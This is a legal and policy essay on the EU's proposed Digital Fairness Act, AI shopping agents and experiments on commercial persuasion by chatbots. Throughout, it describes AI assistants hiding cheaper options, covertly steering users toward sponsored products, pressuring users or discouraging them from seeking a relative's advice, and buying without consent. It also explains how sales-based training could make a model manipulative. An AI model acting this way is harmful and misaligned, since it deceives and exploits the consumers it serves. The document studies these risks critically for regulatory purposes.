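The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) has no threshold of significant harm. It would repeal the UCPD and turn its content into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state instead of through 27 national laws. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the proposal carries over the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the list of practices that are always unfair. Disputes about what counts as a "position of power" or as pressure would therefore probably continue.

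DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) had proposed a bigger change to the general clause, which would expressly state that a trader who exploits digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. Such a rule would have helped with an assistant that is gentle and truthful but uses what a person has confided.

Most of the new material is in a chapter called "Digital fairness". Under Article 5(4)(c), breaking any rule in that chapter is automatically an unfair practice, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An authority that proved the breach would not also have to prove that the average consumer would have decided differently without it.

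The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. Article 5(3) replaces the UCPD's "infirmity" with "disability", keeps age and credulity, and adds any misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this change for recognizing that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not just from belonging to a category.

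European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights organizations, is more critical. Its policy adviser, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), complains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough", even though exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to sales pressure. Both readings are fair. The new wording would cover a user whose husband died last month, whom the old list did not clearly cover. It would still exclude someone who is merely lonely or tired, and an agent that talks to a person every day is well placed to notice those milder states.

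EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but this broader protection was dropped during drafting. Article 12 of the proposal bans profile-based advertising only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive data such as health information. Faraoni's sleepless father might win under this rule because insomnia is arguably health information, but he would probably lose if the company had used only his fear for his baby.

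### Is a conversation an "online interface"?

Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organize or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behavior. The wording comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), whose ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface.

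The DSA's version was written with buttons, menus and pop-ups in mind. In Variant B, the screen may be plain, and the problem is what the assistant says. A deployer could argue that the chat window is the interface and the assistant's replies are content that passes through it, just as a dishonest email does not make the email program deceptive.

The argument is weak for an AI agent. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and the model that writes the replies is software. Article 10 also covers how a trader *operates* an interface. Unlike an email program, which carries other people's messages, the deployer's own product produces the remark about Ana's brother. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use and, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, lists certain AI interactions alongside autoplay and endless scrolling, so the Commission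 evidently regards the way a system converses as part of its design.

A court could still distinguish a general pattern from a single reply. It is natural to say that a deployer designed or operates an assistant in a manipulative way if the assistant regularly discourages users from asking relatives for advice, but less so if it makes one odd remark in a million conversations. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about conversational systems.

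### The ten blacklisted dark patterns

The proposal would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. The examples in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal adds fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways to refuse.

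Several of these have an obvious conversational form. An assistant that brings up the $420 plan every evening after Ana has said no is trying to make her reverse her decision. In Variant B she only hesitated, so the closest pattern is presenting refusal as the wrong choice. An authority could argue that "your brother does not understand you" does this indirectly, but that would stretch a ban that most likely targets buttons reading "No thanks, I like paying more".

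The Commission could add patterns to this part of the list through delegated acts, rules it adopts under powers that a law gives it. In principle, it could blacklist the practice of discouraging users from seeking outside advice a year or two after agents began doing it. Sibony and colleagues support this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a legal dispute, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and banning a practice outright may be one of them.

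### How much an agent may do alone

Articles 26 and 27 contain the rules for AI agents. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, quotes the law professor Christoph Busch as saying that the DFA covers exactly the subjects that the DSA and the AI Act leave out, including AI agents that make purchases.

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by two William Fry lawyers, interprets this as covering AI systems under human oversight and any program that can reorder household supplies unprompted. Because the definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, it may also cover simple rule-based tools, a point Dolejš attributes to the law firm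 Bristows. Software remains covered even if its user approves every purchase.

Whether Article 26 applies depends on what the software can do. The article would cover Dots and Muse. A chatbot that can only recommend a plan and send the user to the supplier's website would seem to fall outside it, even if a commission determined the recommendation, because the chatbot does not conclude contracts.

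Article 26 applies to traders that offer such systems to consumers, whether the agent belongs to one retailer or buys from many. When a consumer first uses the agent, she must actively choose one of three settings. She can confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she has set (such as a price limit), or let the agent buy without asking. The trader must confirm her choice in a form she can keep, and she may change the setting at any time. Before the agent asks her to approve a contract, it must show her the key information, including the price and the seller's identity.

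Article 26(4)(b) overrides the user's choice only if the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant. The agent must then disclose this and ask her to confirm.

| Setting chosen at first use | Proposal that earns the provider nothing | Proposal that pays the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | Agent asks | Agent discloses the payment and asks |
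| Confirm some contracts | Agent asks only if the contract meets her criteria | Agent discloses the payment and asks |
| Confirm nothing | Agent buys alone | Agent discloses the payment and asks |

Legal 500 describes the result as making autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". An agent funded by subscriptions could buy things overnight, while one funded by commissions would have to get the user's approval first. Shopping agents are useful mainly because they save people the trouble of deciding, so the rule gives deployers a commercial reason to do without commissions.

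The clause appears to treat all payments alike, even a small fee that is the same for every merchant and so gives the provider no reason to prefer one. Muse already asks before it buys, so if Meta introduced its planned fee in the EU, the main change would be the disclosure.

The clause is less clear about a retailer's own assistant. A supermarket whose agent sells its own groceries has an interest in the sale. If that interest counts as a conflict, the agent could never reorder detergent by itself, and the third setting would be meaningless for every seller's own assistant. If it does not, a seller could steer customers toward its most profitable products without asking. The negotiators ought to settle this, and could reasonably exempt a seller whose role is obvious.

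Article 27 eases the information duties when both sides of a sale are automated, for example when Ana's assistant buys from a supplier's agent. A machine doesn't need a notice in large print, but easing the duties would make Ana depend even more on her own agent to tell her what matters. Under the preamble, people who use an agent keep their consumer rights, even if they let it buy without asking. For most online purchases in the EU, those rights include 14 days to withdraw, which helps only if Ana finds out about the purchase in time.

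Article 26 does not cover financial services. This is a significant gap because intermediaries traditionally earn commissions on loans, insurance and credit cards, although EU financial law has its own conflict-of-interest rules.

### Does Article 26 forbid steering?

Article 26 does not forbid steering. An agent could search the market, pass over the $300 plan, propose the $420 one and disclose that its supplier pays the deployer a $60 commission. If Ana approves, the deployer has complied with Article 26(4)(b) and keeps the commission, because the clause does not require the agent to mention the cheaper plan.

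Legal 500 overstates the clause when it calls it a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification", because a fiduciary would also have to tell Ana about the $300 plan or give up the $60. According to Dolejš, Busch describes the purpose more modestly, saying the disclosure should keep AI agents from becoming "double agents".

The deployer would still have to obey the rules on misleading practices. If the assistant called the $420 plan the best one for Ana, the statement would be false even if the assistant clearly disclosed the $60. A careful deployer would train its agent to say something vaguer, such as "this plan fits your needs". The two sets of rules would stop an agent from hiding its commission and from making false claims about its recommendation, but an agent that disclosed its commission and worded its recommendation carefully might still legally recommend a worse product.

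The rule's effect also depends on whether people read what they confirm or, as Meta's executives fear, approve by reflex. If most merchants pay the agent's provider, users will see a disclosure with nearly every purchase, and after a few weeks they will learn little from it. The rule would work better if payments were rare, since an occasional warning would stand out.

### Objections to the proposal

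Retailers think the EU should enforce its existing rules instead of writing new ones. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three trade associations (EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe) complain that the proposal would burden businesses that already comply, while sellers outside the EU ignore existing rules. They cite their own 2024 study, which found current law "largely fit for purpose" on dark patterns. In *Digital Fairness Act*, an article written before the proposal, the law firm A&L Goodbody asks whether the act would unnecessarily duplicate current consumer rules, since these are still "bedding down" and enforcement is already increasing.

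They have a point about much of the proposal. Variant A is already unlawful, and a new ban on deceptive interfaces would mostly give authorities a second legal ground for finding it so. Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, reports the Commission's estimates that more than 80 percent of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative marketing, which costs consumers about €10.3 billion a year. If most of those tactics are already illegal, the figures support hiring more inspectors as much as they support passing new law. They also don't measure manipulation by AI agents, which were hardly on the market when researchers studied these sites.

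Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that such design has still spread because regulators must prove unfairness through complicated assessments in each case. A blacklist shortens those cases, which is a good reason for the list of ten patterns but a weaker one for Article 10, whose broad wording would need the same kind of assessment. The argument that new rules duplicate existing law is weakest against Articles 26 and 27, since no current rule requires an agent to ask the user before it makes a purchase that pays its provider.

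Sibony and colleagues support many of the proposal's ideas but find its structure confusing. They think its title is misleading because the act would cover unfair selling in physical shops as well as online, and they would prefer "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation". They approve of Article 3(3), which would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision by law. That is currently the Commission's position in non-binding guidance. They leave open whether, for AI agents, the proposal is technologically neutral and protects consumers well enough.

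Overlap with other laws also causes confusion. Busch thinks the new rules fit well into the existing framework, and laws such as the DSA take precedence over the proposal where they overlap. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the relationship clarified because different authorities enforce the overlapping rules. Companies would also have to work out which law applies.

European Digital Rights' most substantial criticism is that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test. Article 17 mostly requires an off switch for addictive features. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Among the respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred that consumers opt in.

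In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, argued that many adults like these features, for example when a language app counts the days they have practiced in a row. Her argument holds for a language course but is less persuasive for an AI companion, because the people most attached to one are the least likely to switch off whatever keeps them attached.

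Domínguez de Olazábal does not assess the rules on AI agents, but the criticism also applies to them. Article 26 leaves it to users to choose a setting, read disclosures and refuse bad proposals, although they probably got an agent to avoid that kind of work. A default that protected users without any effort on their part would forbid an agent to propose an option its company is paid to promote when the agent has found an equivalent, cheaper one that involves no such payment. The Commission did not propose such a rule. It would be hard to apply to clothes or hotels, where no two products are equivalent, but quite easy to apply to electricity.

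### Where Parliament and the Council stand

Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has adopted a position on the proposal, though both have supported legislation in general terms. Parliament called in December 2023 for a law against addictive design and for action on gaps concerning dark patterns, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. The Council recognized in February 2026 that there were regulatory gaps to address.

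Individual members of Parliament have reacted, mostly to the rules on addictive design. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants addictive features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, predicts that the off switch will turn into another "stupid cookie banner". Christel Schaldemose, also a Social Democrat, questions the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers, arguing that most people can be cheated online.

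The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for rules that require companies to redesign their interfaces. Busch and colleagues' collection cites a timeline under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Agents like Muse will have been choosing products for several years by then, and they may work differently from the agents the Commission had in mind.

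### American laws on companion chatbots

Several American states regulate chatbots that act as companions or therapists, but most of these rules concern safety. New York's and California's statutes, both from 2025, require companies to make clear that the companion is not human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither statute restricts what a company may sell through a companion to someone who has become attached to it.

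Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots requires a chatbot that advertises a product during a conversation to identify the advertisement and disclose any agreement to promote the product. The company may not use what the user has said to decide which product to advertise or how to present it, unless it is advertising the chatbot itself. This restriction goes further than the DFA's rules on agents because it takes away the advantage that a confidant has over an ordinary seller, even if the user would have agreed to the advertisement. But the law covers only mental-health chatbots, so it would not apply to Ana's general assistant.

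### How the rules would apply to Ana

The AI Act does not protect Ana in any of the three variants, because her loss is too small. It is also hard to apply to Variant C, because an assistant that switches her plan while she sleeps does not distort any decision of hers.

Under the DFA, the outcome in Variant A depends on whether the assistant can conclude contracts. If it can, Article 26 would require it to disclose the $60 before Ana signs up, and hiding the payment would be an unfair practice in itself. If it can only recommend, an authority would have to use the rules on misleading practices, as it can today, or Article 10. Two assistants that gave the same bad advice would fall under different rules because one had a "buy" function. Extending the disclosure duty to agents that only advise would remove this inconsistency.

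In Variant B, telling Ana about the $60 commission might make her more suspicious when the assistant urges her not to wait. But Article 26 does not address pressure, so an assistant that disclosed the commission could still belittle her brother. Article 10 is the best of the new rules here, if a court accepts that a conversation is part of an interface and that the remark reflects how the deployer designed or operates its product. Under Article 10, an authority would not need to establish a position of power, which it must do for an aggressive practice.

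The proposal would change the most in Variant C. Because of the $60, the assistant would have to stop and ask Ana for confirmation, even if she had told it never to do so. The deployer would break the law by switching her overnight, whether or not the plan was bad.

If the deployer complied, Ana would wake up to a message offering a plan for $420 and disclosing a $60 commission. She would probably compare the offer with what she pays now. If she pays $450, she would see a $30 saving and might well accept, without learning that she could have saved $150.

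## How far AI systems move consumers' choices

People who want new law tend to believe that AI agents influence consumers strongly and without their noticing, while those who think existing law is enough tend to see ordinary selling with a new tool. Researchers have tested parts of this disagreement since 2024, usually by telling a model what to sell and recording what people then choose. These experiments show what a deployer could do with an agent, but far fewer studies have examined what deployed products do.

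### Steering people toward a sponsored product

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. In January 2024, 528 people in the UK chatted for ten minutes with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4, then chose between two Haruki Murakami novels. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favor one of the novels subtly and without lying. About 36 percent of participants would have switched if the assistant had favored the other novel. About 39 percent did not notice the steering, although the study had told all participants that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The steering also worked on people who noticed it.

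The 36 percent is the gap between steering one way and steering the other. A neutral assistant would presumably have produced a result in between, so the pull in each direction averaged about 18 percentage points. Nobody spent any money, and the researchers deliberately chose two similar books.

In early 2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro) reported a larger and more realistic experiment. In it, 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books each picked a book from a catalog of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

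| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

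The score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time, so placing sponsored books at the top of a search page had almost no effect. Doing the same in a chat made no significant difference. The large effect appeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade, and it was similar for all five models. A law that applied to every shopping chatbot would cover many that have little influence on consumers' choices.

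The results support the claim that influence can be both strong and hidden, although the models persuaded fewer people when they had to conceal what they were doing. Even so, participants chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict, and fewer than one in six said they had noticed any bias.

The models rarely lied. They described sponsored books at greater length and gave the others short, flat descriptions or added warnings about them. Conversations in which a model played down the alternatives were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers did not vary this tactic separately, so they cannot be sure it was the cause. In Variant A, Ana's assistant goes further and omits the $300 plan. It hardly needs to persuade her, because she cannot choose a plan she never sees. Evidence about how well AI systems persuade people therefore matters less for this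 kind of hidden steering than for Variant B.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it. The researchers had predicted that chatbots would raise this share, but it did not differ significantly between the groups. When participants then learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot.

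Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced participants. If so, the finding helps deployers, because persuasion that convinces the judgment is not undue influence under *Odorizzi*. But the catalog came from lists of readers' favorite books, so a sponsored book may have been about as good a choice as any other. The experiment does not show how many people would accept an energy plan that costs 40 percent more for the same electricity.

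Neither experiment included a human bookseller, so neither can show whether AI sells better than a person. The evidence on written advertisements is mixed. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, cites a 2025 study in which AI-written ads did about as well as human-written ones when they targeted the reader's personality, and better when they used general principles of persuasion.

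### What models do when the deployer earns a commission

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond to a mild hint about which products earn the deployer money. No human customers took part. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines, and its instructions encouraged it to favor those airlines but did not require it to. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price.

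Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. These rates differ so much that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

The models' recommendations varied more consistently with the customer's wealth than with the commission, which ranged from 1 to 20 percent. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight in 64 percent of trials with customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of trials with customers who seemed poor. Most models recommended it less often to poorer customers, contrary to the fear that agents will single out the vulnerable. But in another test, with payday lenders as sponsors and a user in financial distress, GPT-5.1 recommended a lender 71 percent of the time.

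Wu and colleagues also had customers ask for a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so rules on misleading omissions fit this behavior better than rules on false statements.

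When the researchers asked models to consider only the customer's interests, many served those interests better, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly served them worse. These two often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9 percent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0 percent, so the basic finding held up. In their first attempt, working only from the published description, they got a rate of 4.7 percent where they expected about 65, because the model that graded the answers used up its word limit before giving a grade. That failure is a reason to be cautious about any single percentage in this field.

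The replication also found a simple defense. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0 percent and zero. This worked because the model already had information on both flights and no instruction to hide either. But Ana could ask for a table and get one that omits the $300 plan. Users also have to suspect that they need the defense. The researchers do not think it solves the problem of payday loans, which the two OpenAI models promoted in all 200 trials.

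### Manipulation and pressure

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants with openly harmful instructions. Its 233 participants discussed hypothetical problems with GPT-4o, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one over budget, and one with a low price but costly subscription fees. Participants rated all four options before and after the conversation.

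One version of the assistant tried to help the participant. A second earned points for steering the participant toward a harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants using the two manipulative assistants switched to a harmful option in about 60 percent of financial cases and 42 percent of emotional cases. Those using the helpful assistant switched in 13 percent of emotional cases. For the helpful assistant's financial cases, the paper reports 28 percent in its results and 36 percent in its abstract.

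Participants switched about as often when the assistant had only a hidden goal as when it also had a list of tactics. This is a problem for legal tests that look for recognizable techniques, such as the seven signs in *Odorizzi*, because an assistant may do as much damage without using them. Most participants also rated the manipulative assistants as helpful.

The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that an assistant can improve people's choices. In emotional cases, participants who talked to the helpful version switched to the good option 28 percent of the time, compared with 12 or 13 percent for the manipulative versions. The benefit was less clear for purchases, where 32 percent switched to the good option but nearly as many, or perhaps more, switched to a harmful one. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether people would have done better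 alone.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of studies on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India and tested the model on finance, health and public policy. They compared conversations with the model to equally one-sided information cards, a stricter test than a comparison with no persuasion. The model changed both beliefs and behavior, and the tests of behavior included decisions to commit money. But the results varied by topic and country, so findings about one product in one place may not carry over.

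Akbulut and colleagues also found that the number of manipulative tactics a model used did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. That limits what a benchmark such as *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) can show about influence. *DarkBench* tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out dark patterns, and other models judged the answers. On average, 48 percent of answers contained a dark pattern, with individual models ranging from 30 to 61 percent.

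The prompts were meant to provoke dark patterns, so ordinary users may see them less often. The average also combines very different behaviors. Brand bias, in which a model favors its own developer's products, is the category closest to steering and appeared in 29 percent of the relevant answers. Another category covers harmful content such as misinformation, which may have nothing to do with selling. All 14 models tested are now several generations old.

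The evidence on personalization is less alarming than theories of computational manipulation suggest. Akbulut and colleagues describe one earlier study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. In the e-book experiment, personalized descriptions were associated with more sponsored choices, but less strongly than faint praise for the alternatives was. An agent that controls how every option is presented may not need to identify a person's weaknesses.

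### Pressure at the moment of leaving

The effect of pressure is easier to isolate when a user has already decided what to do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, five of them modeled on replies from real apps.

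Participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds when the companion replied with a polite farewell. They stayed for 98 seconds if it hinted that it had one more thing to say, 63 seconds if it pretended to grab them by the arm, and 42 seconds if it begged them not to leave, saying it needed them. These are large relative increases, but the longest average delay was under two minutes. The participants had also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no pressing reason to go.

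People stayed because they were curious or angry. They did not report enjoying the extra conversation, and in a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt had no measurable effect, which weakens the comparison between a needy AI companion and the guilt-inducing courier in *Orange Polska*. The researchers suggest that guilt may require a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes.

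A further experiment in the same paper gives some support to the view that market competition limits manipulation. Manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially if the companion was needy or coercive. But the hint about one more thing kept people longest and provoked very few negative replies. Competition may therefore discourage clumsy manipulation but not the most effective kind.

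### Whether disclosure helps

In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels roughly doubled people's scores for spotting promoted books. But they reduced sponsored choices only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. The warning and labels may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm, but they did not cancel out the persuasion.

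*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that a fuller disclosure, which included the chatbot's instructions, halved its effect on users' opinions. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and hide that goal. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated made no difference, even though 98 percent of the people who saw it remembered it. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. In a third group, which also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

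The two experiments are compatible. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label knows that someone paid to promote the product but may still think the chatbot is giving its honest opinion, whereas someone who has read the instructions knows that the chatbot is trying to persuade her. The subject may matter too, since people have more reason to defend their political views than to turn down a novel. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that such notices could have less effect as people get used to them, and that their reliability depends on the company that writes them.

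The EU's proposed Article 26 would require a payment notice that falls somewhere between these two disclosures. Ana would learn about a conflict of interest but not what the assistant had done because of it. None of these experiments tested such a notice or the fuller disclosure that fiduciary law would require, which would also reveal the $300 plan.

*LLMAdBench* cites 2025 research in which people often failed to recognize personalized ads in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred the answers that did not disclose them. Some users may not want disclosure, but this preference is weak evidence of consent because people cannot accept an ad they have not noticed. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants mostly began to dislike such ads after the survey started asking about them. Twenty-two said the ads had reduced their trust in the chatbot, while 120 tended to trust it because it was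 accurate and helpful.

### When the agent does the shopping

When an AI agent buys something for a consumer, a seller can influence the agent instead of the consumer. In *SusBench*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared five agents with 29 people. They inserted dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites and set 313 tasks, such as buying a particular item without unwanted extras.

People and agents had similar weaknesses. Both avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time. They avoided more obvious tricks, such as fake reviews and buttons that shame the user for refusing, more than 85 percent of the time. Few people were tested, but the results give little reason to expect an agent to protect its user from designs that already fool her. They also suggest that the proposed EU ban on presenting refusal as the wrong choice may target one of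 the less effective patterns.

Agents did much worse in Li, Epperson and colleagues' *CAVEAT* (2026), which used nine simulated marketplaces. In each of its 52 main tasks, exactly one product met all the user's requirements and was best on every preference. Across five model families, agents bought that product in 78.6 percent of runs on a neutral site. The rate fell to 17.3 percent when the researchers added eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, fees disclosed late and claims of scarcity, without changing the products or prices.

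The scoring counts a slightly inferior purchase as a failure just like a terrible one, so the drop does not show how much money users would lose. Real shops may also use fewer of these techniques at once, but a single technique could cause much of the drop. On general shopping tasks, sponsored placement alone reduced the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, from 100 to 63 percent.

That result contrasts with the e-book experiment, where sponsored placement barely affected what people chose. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that an agent can be influenced by something its user would ignore. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, moving an inferior product to a sponsored position near the top raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60 runs. Agents had looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs before the move, so its position affected how they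 judged it as well as whether they saw it.

Agents can choose better when they reason more or are made to check their work. On the general shopping tasks with all eight techniques turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 52 percent of runs at a low reasoning setting and 90 percent at a high one. With a catalog of more than 2,000 products, the agent failed every time even at the high setting, because it stopped on the first of 88 pages. When the researchers made it settle the user's goals before browsing and check its decision before buying, it succeeded in 80 percent of runs.

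More reasoning costs the deployer money, so a company that charges a flat subscription may keep the reasoning setting low and leave its users' agents easier for sellers to steer. The research also suggests an innocent explanation for Variant C. The assistant may have bought the $420 plan because of how the supplier's website presented it, not because of the $60 commission.

### What researchers have seen in deployed products

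Nearly all the results so far come from models that followed researchers' instructions. The clearest observations of products in use come from an audit of six companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times for each app and read all 1,200 replies to the goodbyes.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
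|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used any of these tactics, so a company can evidently offer a companion without them. The audit does not show that the other companies intended these replies, and Character.ai hosts characters that its users create. No real people took part, so the audit also cannot show whether the replies made users stay longer.

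Advertising in chatbots is already common, but researchers have mostly studied imitations of it. Maier and colleagues note that Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by the end of that year. If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers, the closest condition in the e-book experiment is sponsored placement rather than the persuasive chatbot, so the 61 percent figure is not evidence against ChatGPT's present ads. It would be relevant if a deployer let payments shape the chatbot's answers.

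None of these studies tested Muse or Dots. Kran and colleagues point out that companies give their products private instructions that outsiders cannot systematically test, and those instructions may make a product behave better or worse than the underlying model. The best-documented example of a company steering consumers for commission is still Trivago, which did so without conversing with them.

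### What the evidence means for the legal tests

The evidence is strongest on distortion of choice, which matters in deciding whether a practice is aggressive or misleading under EU and UK law. An agent instructed to sell can change what many people choose, often without their noticing. After *Compass Banca*, however, an authority must establish the effect of the particular practice, and the models differ too much for it to rely on results from another product. It would have to test the deployer's own agent with the same instructions the agent has when serving real users.

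There is less evidence about pressure. The largest effects on people's choices came from selective praise and faint criticism, which fit the rules on misleading conduct better than those on aggressive practices. The goodbye experiment tested pressure, but it measured seconds of attention, not purchases. None of the experiments examined the situation in Variant B, where an assistant hurries someone and discourages her from asking a relative.

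Trust is harder to test in a laboratory because it can take months to develop, and participants generally first used the assistant on the day of the experiment. Many readily accepted its advice and found it helpful, but that falls short of the trust an undue-influence claim requires. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a longer relationship could make people either easier to persuade or more skeptical.

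The evidence is weakest on consumer injury, which American unfairness law requires. The flight experiments used a real price difference but had no buyers. Participants in the e-book experiment expected to receive a real book, but the sponsored books were chosen at random, not because they were more expensive. To calculate what steering costs consumers, a regulator would need the deployer's sales records and the offers its agent passed over.

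The experiments cannot show whether Ana authorized a purchase or whether a deployer knew about her weakness, and none tested the kind of threat that duress requires. They also provide little evidence about people with a serious disadvantage, whom the law of unconscionable dealing protects. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, for good ethical reasons. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to move toward a harmful purchase, but this does not show how an agent would affect someone who is confused, bereaved or deeply attached to it.

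## Whose influence it is, and whose decision

In the older cases, one person (a mother superior, a husband, a school superintendent) influenced another's decision. With an AI agent, there may be no person who intended the influence, or no decision by the user to influence. In Variant B, perhaps nobody at the deployer thought of telling a customer that her brother did not understand her. In Variant C, Ana made no decision about the $420 plan.

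### How manipulation can arise without a manipulator

A company can end up with a manipulative assistant by training it for results. Suppose the deployer scores each practice conversation by whether the customer signs up, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If customers who call a relative tend to drop out, the model may learn to discourage the call, even though no engineer wrote or wanted that behavior. Rewarding long conversations could similarly teach the model to discourage customers from leaving.

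The model cannot be a defendant, so the issue for Ana is what the law requires of the company. Often the law does not require intention. The UCPD and the FTC's tests do not, and neither does undue influence on Lord Justice Cotton's reading.

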